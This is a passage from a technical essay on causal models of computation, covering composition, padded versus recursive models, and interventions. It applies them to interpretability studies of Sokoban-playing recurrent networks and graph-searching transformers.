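| Set C to E | C becomes 1 | C stays at 0 |
| Who helps | Bea and Cam | Bea only |

When we set only A, B is still 0 when the second line runs and becomes 1 afterwards. Intervening on B holds it at 1 for the whole run, so Cam sees that Bea is going and stays at home.

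Ordinary causal models can't give this pair of answers, because they obey a rule called composition. If setting A to 1 would make B and C both 1, then setting A and B to 1 must also make C equal to 1. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) gives the general rule in the notation of Galles and Pearl, who made it one of the two main rules of their logic of causal models:

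if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u).

Here u is the input, and Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes when we set X to x. The rule holds for equations because a solution in which B is already 1 remains a solution when we replace B's equation with "B = 1". If we read the neighbours' program as a set of simultaneous equations and set A to 1, B is 1 exactly when C is 0. The equations then have two solutions, and exactly one neighbour helps in each.

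We could restore composition by giving B a separate variable for each time, with B0 for what Cam sees and B1 for what Bea ends up doing. Setting A to 1 makes B1 equal to 1 but leaves B0 at 0. If we also set B1 to 1, nothing changes, and Cam still goes unless we set B0 to 1.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, acknowledge this repair but think requiring times in every model is too strict, because we may not know the order in which a system computes things. Their example is an image generator that draws clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but might draw no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

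Ibeling and Icard also show that programs in general have to obey only a few very weak rules about interventions. A program can try to flip a variable and then check whether it changed. If it didn't, an intervention must be holding it fixed. The program's behavior can therefore depend on the intervention itself, even when the intervention sets the variable to the value it would have had anyway. This lets Ibeling and Icard build a program for any finite set of claims about interventions that is consistent with the rules. The program checks which interventions are in force and then writes the results the claims require.

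### When equations and programs agree

A year later, Ibeling and Icard identified a class of equation models and a class of programs that always give the same answers to "what if" questions. Both have an infinite list of variables.

The equation models are the computable models described earlier, in which one program can compute any variable from the others. Each variable can depend on any number of variables, but only on those with earlier times. A program must also be able to compute each variable's time.

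The programs are Turing machines with two tapes. A machine can use its work tape freely, but it can write to each square of its variable tape only once. Each square of the variable tape holds one variable, and a run counts as a solution only if it eventually fills every one. A planner that never examines LL would therefore still have to write something in LL's square, such as the empty value, so these programs already resemble padded models.

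The programs must meet three further conditions:

- Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. This excludes programs that react to the intervention itself.
- Each variable has a computable time, and variables influence only those with later times. This excludes loops such as the one in the neighbours' program, where B affects E, E affects C, C affects D and D affects B.
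- The program produces a solution under every computable intervention. This excludes programs that sometimes get stuck.

A program can write each variable only once and still violate the first condition. Suppose a program writes C = 1 if B's square is blank and C = 0 if it isn't, and then writes B = 1. Both variables end up as 1. If we hold B at 1 from the start, its square is never blank, so C becomes 0.

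By the equivalence theorem, for every equation model of this kind there is a program of this kind with the same solution under every computable intervention, and vice versa. To turn equations into a program, Ibeling and Icard use a routine that computes one variable at a time. When it needs an earlier variable that is still blank, it calls itself to compute that one first. These calls must end because times are whole numbers and get smaller with each call.

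Turning a program into equations requires a function for each variable X. The function takes values for all the other variables, holds them fixed, runs the program until it writes X, and returns the value written. The first condition ensures that this value is correct when the other variables have the values they would have had without being held fixed.

*Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) extends the equivalence to programs that read random bits from a separate tape. Fixing those bits makes the program deterministic, so the same argument applies. A planner that samples possible futures at random could therefore meet the conditions too.

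When some functions give no value for some inputs, every equation model still has a matching program, but some programs have no matching equation model. A planner whose search might never end under some intervention could be one of these programs.

### What is hard to compute

Checking whether claims about interventions are consistent is no harder with infinitely many variables. Ibeling and Icard prove that deciding whether some model makes a given set of claims true is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. Answers to NP-complete problems are easy to check but may be hard to find. For claims about the results of interventions, the number of variables to consider grows only in proportion to the length of the claims. If the claims also mention which variables influence which, the number grows with the square of that length, or with the cube if every variable depends only on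 the moment just before it.

The model built in the proof uses only the variables that the claims mention if the claims are about results, and adds finitely many others if they are about influence. So if any model in this class fits a finite list of experimental results, one with finitely many variables does too, which favours the padded view.

In the endless chain described earlier, X1 copies X2, X2 copies X3 and so on. Any finite number of these claims can be true together, but not all of them. Each variable must get its value before the variable that copies it, so the full chain would need an endless series of earlier steps, which is impossible if there is a first step. A model whose variables stand for positions can therefore cover any chosen depth of search, but not all depths at once.

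Finding out what a particular model implies can be much harder. Whether one variable influences another may be undecidable, much as Icard found for direct causes. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no general method can determine whether a given program would halt with a given result after an intervention. A finite padded model avoids both problems, but it may have far too many cases to try in practice.

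### Models that list outcomes directly

Peters and Halpern take a more general approach. In a generalised structural-equation model, a single function takes an input and an intervention and returns the set of possible outcomes. The function doesn't have to solve equations or run a program to find them. The only requirement is that any variable we set keeps that value in every outcome. The model also specifies which interventions are allowed.

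These models can represent systems that change continuously, such as electrical circuits, which have no "next" moment to write an equation for. They can also represent some small systems that equations can't. In one example, there are two shells, and shell 1 hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over either way, but Suzy wins the dollar only if she picks shell 1. An equation that computes her winnings from the final state of the shells would have to give two different answers for the same state. Adding a variable for Suzy's pick solves the problem, but Peters and Halpern consider the variable redundant because the intervention already specifies her pick.

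These models need not satisfy composition. Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, show that composition corresponds to a property they call coherence. Coherence requires that if an outcome of an intervention gives Y the value y, it remains a possible outcome when we also set Y to y. A generalised model without coherence could specify that both neighbours help when we set A, but only Bea helps when we set A and B.

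The drawback of this freedom is that the models have no mechanisms. Peters and Halpern point out that we cannot draw them as causal graphs, so we cannot use tools that depend on graphs, including the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions. A generalised model could list a planner's choice after every intervention without showing how a search produced it. Its list of variables, which can be infinite, is also fixed, so it doesn't create variables during a run as a dynamic model does.

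### Planners that meet the conditions

None of these papers applies its results to tree search, but we can check their conditions against the planners discussed earlier.

A planner with a maximum depth meets the conditions if it writes the value of each position once, after the values of the positions that follow it, and fills in empty values for positions it doesn't use. Suppose the maximum depth is two, and the quick scores and the facts about which positions are settled all have time 0. The planner can decide at time 1 whether to expand L and at time 2 whether to expand LL. The answer for LL is always no, because two is the maximum depth. The planner then finds the value of LL at time 3 and the value of L at time 4, and makes its choice at time 5. The same times work for every input. For this planner, the padded and recursive models agree about every intervention on these variables.

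The times can fail if the planner's order of search depends on what it finds. Suppose it starts with whichever of L and R has the higher quick score, and expands the other only if the first turns out to be worth less than 6. Then the value of L determines whether the planner expands R on some inputs, and the value of R determines whether it expands L on others. Since each can influence the other, no single set of times works for every input.

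Halpern and Peters allow the order of the variables to differ between inputs, but this helps only if no intervention changes where the planner starts. Naming variables by step is more reliable, because "the value of the first position examined" always comes before "whether the planner expands the second". But to intervene on the value of L, we must then first find out when the planner examines it.

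Lazy evaluation causes a different failure. On input C, LL is worth 4, and LLL, one of the positions after it, is worth 2. If we set the value of LL to 4, which it would have been anyway, a lazy planner never creates LLL. LLL then has no value instead of 2, which breaks composition. A planner that stores its results and checks the store before searching would fail in the same way.

No padded model with only these variables can reproduce the lazy planner's answers. A padded model could reproduce them if it had an extra variable for each position, recording whether we had supplied that position's value from outside. This is the same remedy as adding a variable for Suzy's pick.

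### A best score that changes during the search

Many planners also overwrite their memory. The planner that scored L1, L2, R1 and R2 at 3, 7, 5 and 6 could store only the best score so far and the first move that led to it, rather than every score. The best score would start at 0, and the planner would replace both stored values whenever it found a higher score.

| | Start | After L1 (3) | After L2 (7) | After R1 (5) | After R2 (6) |
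|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, no intervention | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Move | none | left | left | left | left |
| Best score, held at 7 throughout | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Move | none | none | none | none | none |
| Best score, set to 4 only after L2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Move | none | left | left | right | right |

Without an intervention, the best score ends at 7 and the planner goes left. If we hold the best score at 7 throughout, no position scores higher, so the planner never records a move. As in the neighbours' example, the intervention gives the variable its usual final value, but the program needs to read the value it normally has earlier in the run.

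To repair the model, we can give each version of the best score its own variable. If s(k) is the k-th score and Best(k) is the best of the first k, the rules are:

- Best(k) is the larger of Best(k − 1) and s(k).
- Move(k) is the first move that leads to the k-th position if s(k) > Best(k − 1), and Move(k − 1) otherwise.

Every variable now depends only on earlier ones, and composition holds. Setting Best(4) to 7 changes nothing, and setting Best(2) to 4 makes the planner go right, as the table shows. To hold the best score at 7 throughout, we have to set all five versions, from Best(0) to Best(4).

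Compilers use a similar method called static single assignment, which gives a separate name to each place in the program's text that assigns a value. *Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* gives the example of i = i + 1 and j = j × i, which become i2 = i1 + 1 and j2 = j1 × i2. Where two branches of a program meet, a special function selects the version from the branch that ran. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (2021) describes a variant that links this selection to the condition controlling the branch, much as a padded model links the value of L to whether the planner expands it. An assignment inside a loop has only one name but runs many times, so we also have to number the passes.

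The main drawback is the number of variables. If a search scores 200 positions, its one best score becomes 201 variables. More generally, a memory with m cells needs up to m × T variables over T steps. A value the planner stores at one step and uses much later may also need a copy at every step in between. Ibeling and Icard add chains of such copies when they convert a model into one where each variable depends only on the moment just before. They also prove that in such a model any influence across a longer gap passes through some variable in between. If a network works this way, an experimenter should be able to find some trace of a stored score at every step until the network uses it.

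We also have to know the step at which to intervene. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) defines interventions so that each changes a variable only at the steps it specifies. It also proposes structure interventions, which change part of a variable's rule at a given step, and notes that standard interventions cannot express them. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover these changes because it concerns only interventions that set variables. Therefore, even when the recursive and padded models give the same results for every value we could set, the recursive model specifies that every level shares a rule, which the padded model's variables don't express.

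### What this means for testing a network

For interventions that set variables, the definition of constructive abstraction determines which of the two kinds of answer is right. This is an inference from the definition and does not come from these papers. Suppose a network without feedback has a simple model as its constructive abstraction. We set the part of the network that corresponds to A and record the state of the part that corresponds to B. If we run the network again and set both parts to those states, nothing changes, because the network is an ordinary causal model and obeys composition. Both interventions have translations in the simple model, so it must also give the same result for both and therefore obey composition too.

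This rules out the neighbours' program, the lazy planner and the planner with a single variable for its best score as abstractions of such a network, unless we add the variables that restore composition. The argument also covers a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, because unrolling it gives a network without feedback. If we instead hold a unit fixed for the whole run, we are intervening as Icard does on programs, and composition may fail. Ibeling and Icard mention a 1991 study by Balkenius and Gärdenfors that held nodes of neural networks fixed in a similar way and found that some core principles of this kind of reasoning failed. To compare a recurrent network with a padded model, an experimenter should therefore change a unit at chosen steps and let the network compute the unit's later values.

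## What recurrent networks that play Sokoban contain

Recurrent networks are the hardest case for a causal model with a fixed list of variables, because they can compute for longer on some inputs than on others. One of the best understood recurrent planners, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, appears to search, but nobody has found a search tree inside it. Its plan is more like a map of the board that the network updates several times per move.

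### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have 10 × 10 squares, with walls around the edge.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning. They supplied no model of the game and no search procedure. Their most reliable design was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory consists of channels, which are grids of numbers with the same layout as the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers in the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights for every square. (It also receives a summary of the whole board.)

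The version called DRC(3,3) has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move. Each run-through is a tick. If s is the network's state, i is the encoded picture of the board and f is one tick, the state after move t's computation is

s(t) = f( f( f( s(t − 1), i(t) ), i(t) ), i(t) ).

The state carries over from one move to the next, so a plan can go on developing while the player walks.

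Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the network's behaviour. After training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of standard levels it hadn't seen before, compared with 84% for a system that simulated moves with an explicit model. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making DRC networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start helped them solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra time would help a search, but it might also help other processes, and behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

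### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for a plan inside the network. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from a network's activity. For each square, their main probe predicted which way the player would next push a box from there, if at all. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

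The researchers then altered the activity at one square so that the probe would give a different direction. On hard levels, the player's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three other directions worked in 82.5%. Interventions using a similar probe for the player's own movements had much weaker effects, 7.1% and 20.7% respectively. When the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one.

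The player also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They argue that training favours it because the plan has more time to develop before a push that the player can't undo. Several results support this:

- On hard levels, plans at the start of a circle were worse than plans at the same time in other episodes. Their F1 scores, which take account of both false alarms and misses, were 51% and 68%.
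- Plans grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles and by 1.37 at other times.
- Six forced waiting steps at the start eliminated about 75% of early circles.
- When the researchers replaced each circle with an equally long wait, the player made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

Some circles are probably accidental, but most seem to serve the same purpose as waiting. The network therefore varies how much it computes before it pushes a box, even though each move gets three ticks.

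Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, independently found similar plans in another DRC(3,3). Probes that used the activity at a single square did nearly as well as probes that used the 3 × 3 block around it, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. When the network was made to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its plan became steadily more accurate. In individual levels, they saw paths grow tick by tick, forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Some paths changed after reaching an obstacle. They compared this process to bidirectional search, which searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

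They also built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, half with routes for the player and half with routes for a box. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
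| Player's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also changed to follow the long route. This is good evidence that the network uses the plan, but weaker evidence that it runs a particular algorithm. Adding a pattern can produce activity that no real level would produce, just as no real input to the equality network would set both H1 and H2 to 1. Interchange interventions avoid this problem, but these experiments did not use them.

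In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), teams of AI agents studied the same question with a trained network but without access to Bush and colleagues' results. On average they recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings, and they did best on those that came from probes. They did not find that the network plans in both directions, and the main evidence for this now comes from the network's weights.

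### How the weights build a plan

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a probe that read out the value of a plan. The benefit of waiting also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, expands on the same level.

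In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, reached a different conclusion after studying the weights. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels and classed 59 as path channels, most of which represent movement in one direction. For instance, a box-right channel is active on squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Of the path channels, 20 are for boxes, 10 are for the player and 29 combine several directions.

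The network starts a plan at both ends, the boxes and the targets. The first weights to process the board activate path channels near each box, in the direction it could travel, and near each target, on the side from which a box could arrive. Other weights extend these pieces of path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. A weaker set of weights makes a path turn by passing activity to a channel for another direction, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop a path from growing through them.

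The same weights also prune paths. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backward from the target reaches a fork, continues straight, turns a corner and hits a wall. The activity at the wall becomes strongly negative, and this negative activity spreads back along the path to the fork. The chosen branch weakens, and the other one grows until it meets the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves and 48.9% for channels that represent imminent ones. They expected the second figure to be lower because negative activity in those channels also has other uses.

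One of those uses is competition. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes are active. But channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so a slight advantage for "down" grows until "right" disappears. Removing the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path to a value because it rises or falls according to what lies further along the path, and the network selects the strongest path. The earlier probe for value may have failed because the value is spread along the path and the same numbers also represent the plan.

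The strength of a path is an odd kind of value because it doesn't measure the path's length, even though training penalised every move. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first. In one test, the researchers started it with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The longer route arrived with stronger activity, and the network chose it. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one.

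### Testing the account

If path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more harm than erasing that of other channels. The researchers replaced a group's activity with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty state. This removed anything the group had carried over from earlier moves. The solve rate fell by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. It fell by 41.3% for a random set of 37 path channels, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

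They also edited channels on 10,000 moves to try to make the player take a different action.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Activity read by the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
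| Activity read by the 2024 player probe | 20.7% |

The first two scores provide little evidence about planning, because those channels lie just before the output and would control the action in almost any network. The box path channels provide more. The score for the player's path is low partly because that path matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where the player was.

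Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar path channels and similar weights for extending paths. Most also had the same pattern of competition. The account still leaves 21 channels unlabeled, some of which seem to matter on harder levels. It also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes partway through a plan, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen route.

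Even so, the parts they do understand allow a comparison with textbook search.

| | Textbook tree search | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Whole positions, each reached by a sequence of moves | Directions of future movement at each square, with each box treated separately |
| How it looks ahead | Generates the positions that follow from a given one | Extends many paths at once, one square at a time |
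| What guides it | A rule for which position to expand next | A preference for going straight, and other preferences not yet understood |
| How it evaluates | Computes a position's value from later positions | Spreads positive and negative activity along a path in both directions |

A map of directions can't represent an exact search when there are boxes to push, which may be one reason the network fails on many difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network solves 99.3% of ordinary levels but only 42.8% of the hardest set, which rises to 49.7% with six waiting steps.

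### Squares and ticks instead of a tree

These papers don't discuss causal models whose variables change with the input, but their findings bear on all three views.

A padded model indexed by square and tick fits this network much better than a padded model of a search tree, because the network has no units to align with LL or any other later position. Every square has a number in every channel on every level, so we can always copy "push right from this square" from one run into another. The units for a square also stay in the same place, apart from small fixed offsets in some channels. With eight directions (four for boxes and four for the player), 100 squares and 360 ticks, the most that a limit of 120 moves allows, the model has a manageable 288,000 variables, far fewer than a deep search tree would need.

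We still have to choose the variables carefully. Suppose the player will push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, then transfers it to a short-term channel once the first push is over, so "the second box's push from this square" has no fixed location. For this network, it works better to name pushes by their order than by the box involved, because "the next push from this square" does have a fixed location.

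Matching ticks between runs is harder because, after 12 ticks, the plan may be complete on an easy level and barely started on a hard one. Copying activity between them would then mix two stages of planning. The right number of ticks also depends on the network. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained related Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per move. Using Bush and colleagues' probes, they found that a four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two then performed almost equally well. A causal model with variables for every update would have to treat these networks differently, but a model of the settled plan might fit both.

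Carrying over the state also let the networks manage with few layers. With the smallest amount of computation per move that Anokhin and colleagues tested, the best recurrent network had four layers, while the best network without carried-over state had eight and performed worse. An unrolled model of one move would miss the computation the recurrent network had done on earlier moves.

A dynamic causal model would also specify that the same weights extend paths at every square and every tick. If the rule is simply "continue until something blocks the path", it should work on boards of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's final part, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with probes for the next action. The altered network solved many larger levels, including a 13 × 17 level. On a simple zigzag path, it solved boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on boards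 of 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how long it waited.

The later study found that activity fades as a path grows, so plans stop extending after about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's state by 1.2 kept the activity strong for longer. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork, which it had failed before. But a larger factor could make the network unstable. At 1.4, the plan on a 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

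Changing the weights alters the rule at every square and tick at once, which is the kind of intervention the dynamic view was designed for. The intervention also shows that the simplest version of the rule is wrong. A better version would include the path's strength and how much strength it loses with each square.

However, the network doesn't create variables for new positions as it searches. It has variables for every square from the first tick, and the search changes only their values. The number of updates can vary, and it depends partly on the search itself if the player paces when its plan is poor. Changing structure therefore plays a much smaller role here than in the recursive planner.

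A coarse model in which each possible push of a box has a strength and the strongest wins seems to describe the competition well. But the same units represent both the plan and a path's strength (its value), and an alignment can't assign the same units to two variables. We would have to merge plan and value into one variable, so we couldn't change a path's value without changing the plan. A model that equated value with route length would also make the wrong prediction in the test with routes of 13 and 7 squares.

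Interventions on these values may have to last several ticks, because neighbouring squares keep updating them. Bush and colleagues repeated their changes to the short route at every step. An interchange intervention at a single tick might fail because the network repairs its plan, even if the coarse model identified the right units.

It is uncertain how far these conclusions apply to other networks. The DRC's layers have the same layout as the board and use the same weights at every position, which makes a map of directions a natural way to store a plan. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but nobody has traced its algorithm in as much detail.

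## What transformers of fixed depth contain when they search

Unlike the Sokoban network, which can keep planning while the player walks, a transformer applies each of its layers once before it produces an output. It represents its input as a row of tokens, such as words, graph nodes or the squares of a board, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens, and a small network then usually processes each token separately. Because the number of layers is fixed, any search within one pass has a maximum depth, which a padded model could use as its limit. That depth depends on what the network does with each layer, which differs a good deal between trained networks.

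### One step up the tree per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each input lists the edges of a binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The network writes out the path from the root to the goal, one node per pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

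The network works backward from the goal. Suppose the goal is node 12, and the path to it includes the edges 3→8, 8→5 and 5→12. The first layer attaches each edge's start node to its end node, and copies the goal into the last token, where the network chooses its next step. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies 5 into the last token. The head in layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies in 8, and so on. Five layers follow the first, so the network can go back five edges. If the goal is only four edges away, the head in layer 6 doesn't go back another edge.

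This fits a small padded model very well, although Brinkmann and colleagues do not use that term. The model has five variables, one for each node from one to five edges above the goal, and the last ones are empty on short paths. To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the output carries only that node's name, nothing should change. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This interchange intervention keeps the variable's value fixed, so it shows that the rest of the other tree doesn't matter, but it doesn't test whether a different node would change the answer in the predicted way.

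On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces of path in tokens with spare capacity, such as commas, and merges pieces that overlap. If the last token holds the path from B to the goal and a comma holds the path from A to B, merging them extends the path up to A in one step. A probe could read these stored pieces after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.82%. Replacing them with pieces from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five edges, and a clear effect on longer paths.

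The network stores these pieces before it reads the goal, because each token receives information only from earlier ones. The path stored at one comma usually starts from node 6, but it starts elsewhere if node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. The path above node 6 therefore has no fixed location, unlike the path stored at a given comma.

As a shortcut, the last two layers also favour children of the current node that aren't leaves, since a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal. A model that includes only climbing is almost exact up to five edges. Beyond that, an accurate model also has to include merging and some guessing.

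Brinkmann and colleagues note that their training method forces the network to unroll the whole recursive structure in one pass. They confirmed the climbing rule directly from the weights of layer 2, but the later layers were too complicated to check this way, so the evidence that all five layers follow one rule comes from the replacement test.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Climbing a tree involves no choices, because every node has only one parent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used directed acyclic graphs, where a node can have several incoming and outgoing edges. Its six-layer transformers received a graph of up to 41 nodes, a start and a goal, and had to output the next node on a path between them. A problem's look-ahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter.

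Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. Large look-aheads are exponentially rare in simple random graphs, and a network trained on such graphs had low accuracy even at a look-ahead of 5. The researchers therefore built a balanced set in which every look-ahead was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. After training on 883 million balanced examples, a network was almost perfect at every look-ahead up to 20, the largest its input could hold.

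This network seems to search from every node at once. Each node's token holds the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps, or sometimes the set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, a token finds another token at the edge of its set and adds that token's set to its own, so the set can double in size.

To check this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time, kept the ones that affected the answer, and worked out which parts of the input each weight depended on. This produced a diagram of the computation for each of 2,000 inputs. They counted an input as explained if unbroken chains of merges connected every node on the path to the answer. Merging explained almost all inputs in the trained networks, and the method found no merging in an untrained one. But they did not swap one set for another and predict the new answer, which causal abstraction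 would require. They also acknowledge that the networks may use other methods alongside merging.

The merges often combined smaller sets than were available. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger, although it had enough layers to go further. The number of layers limits how far a network can search, but a trained network may fall well short of that limit. Training also became less reliable as graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn more easily, though all the networks tested were small.

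### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that for every k of at least 3, some k-layer transformer can look

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead before each move of a depth-first search. Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends, then returns to the last node with an untried edge. With six layers, the look-ahead is 9, and the layers divide the work as follows:

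- Layer 1 gathers the two ends of each edge in one token and copies the goal to every token.
- Layer 2 finds the nodes within one step of each end. It also works out which moves ordinary depth-first search would allow.
- Layers 3, 4 and 5 merge these sets, which extends their range to two, four and then eight steps.
- Layer 6 looks for an unvisited neighbour of the current node whose set contains the goal.

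The neighbour is itself one step away, which makes nine. A seventh layer would raise the look-ahead to 17.

The proof assumes that every token can receive information from every other, including later ones. The list of numbers for each token grows in proportion to the number of nodes, N, and the precision of those numbers grows with log N. The look-ahead only determines whether a neighbour can reach the goal in time, so if two neighbours both can, the network takes the one with the lower label, even if the other is closer. If neither can, it falls back on ordinary depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi therefore do not claim that the extra layers make the search exponentially faster in the worst case.

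Their theorem about learning is much narrower and concerns a two-layer network that does depth-first search without the extra look-ahead. The first layer is fixed, and training adjusts only the attention scores in the second, from a specially chosen starting point. All the training data come from one small graph under every relabelling of its nodes. In the example search, the network visits the children of one node in turn and returns after each. After training on this data, the network's error approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. All their theorems have computer-checked proofs, but none of the theorems shows that training would produce the nine-step look-ahead.

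How far a transformer of fixed depth can search depends on the algorithm it uses. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that has to determine which nodes of a graph are connected. Each layer can triple the distance covered, so L layers can handle shortest paths of up to 3^L steps. If the weights can't be negative, no such network with L layers can handle every graph with shortest paths one step longer.

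| Six-layer network | Reach in one pass | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finder | 5 edges by climbing, more by merging | Interventions on a trained network |
| Ma and Sojoudi's construction | 9 steps | Proof that such a network exists |
| Saparov and colleagues' graph searcher | 20 steps, the most tested | Accuracy of a trained network |
| Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer | 729 steps | Proof, with a matching limit for nonnegative weights |

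The tasks differ, so this isn't a ranking, but it shows that we can't determine how deep a padded model must be by counting layers. Ma and Sojoudi prove only that a network can reach at least 9, so the 9 is not an upper limit.

Ye and colleagues also found that their simplified network learns the general algorithm if most training graphs are within the limit, but learns to guess from how many edges each node has if too many are beyond it. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in those chains has nine steps, exactly the limit for two layers. A padded model of the general algorithm would have had enough variables for these networks but would still have described their computation incorrectly.

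These limits apply to a single pass. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) shows that a transformer of constant depth can choose the next step of several search algorithms if its input includes a record of the earlier steps. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shallow transformer can learn depth-first search in a tree it can discover only by moving through it. After training on trees one and two levels deep, it succeeds on deeper ones. In both cases, each pass chooses only one step, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of the search. The search history is in the input, where an experimenter can read it.

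### Why a tree-shaped model can fail

Suppose two paths leave node 1: 1→2→3→4→5 and 1→6→7→8→9. The goal is 5. A network that merges sets in the simplest way, by adding to each set the sets of all the nodes already in it, would hold the following.

| Node | Reachable within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
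| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

The network goes from 1 to 2 because the final set for 2 contains the goal. A tree-shaped causal model makes the same choice by backing up values: 4 is good because it leads to 5, 3 because it leads to 4, and 2 because it leads to 3.

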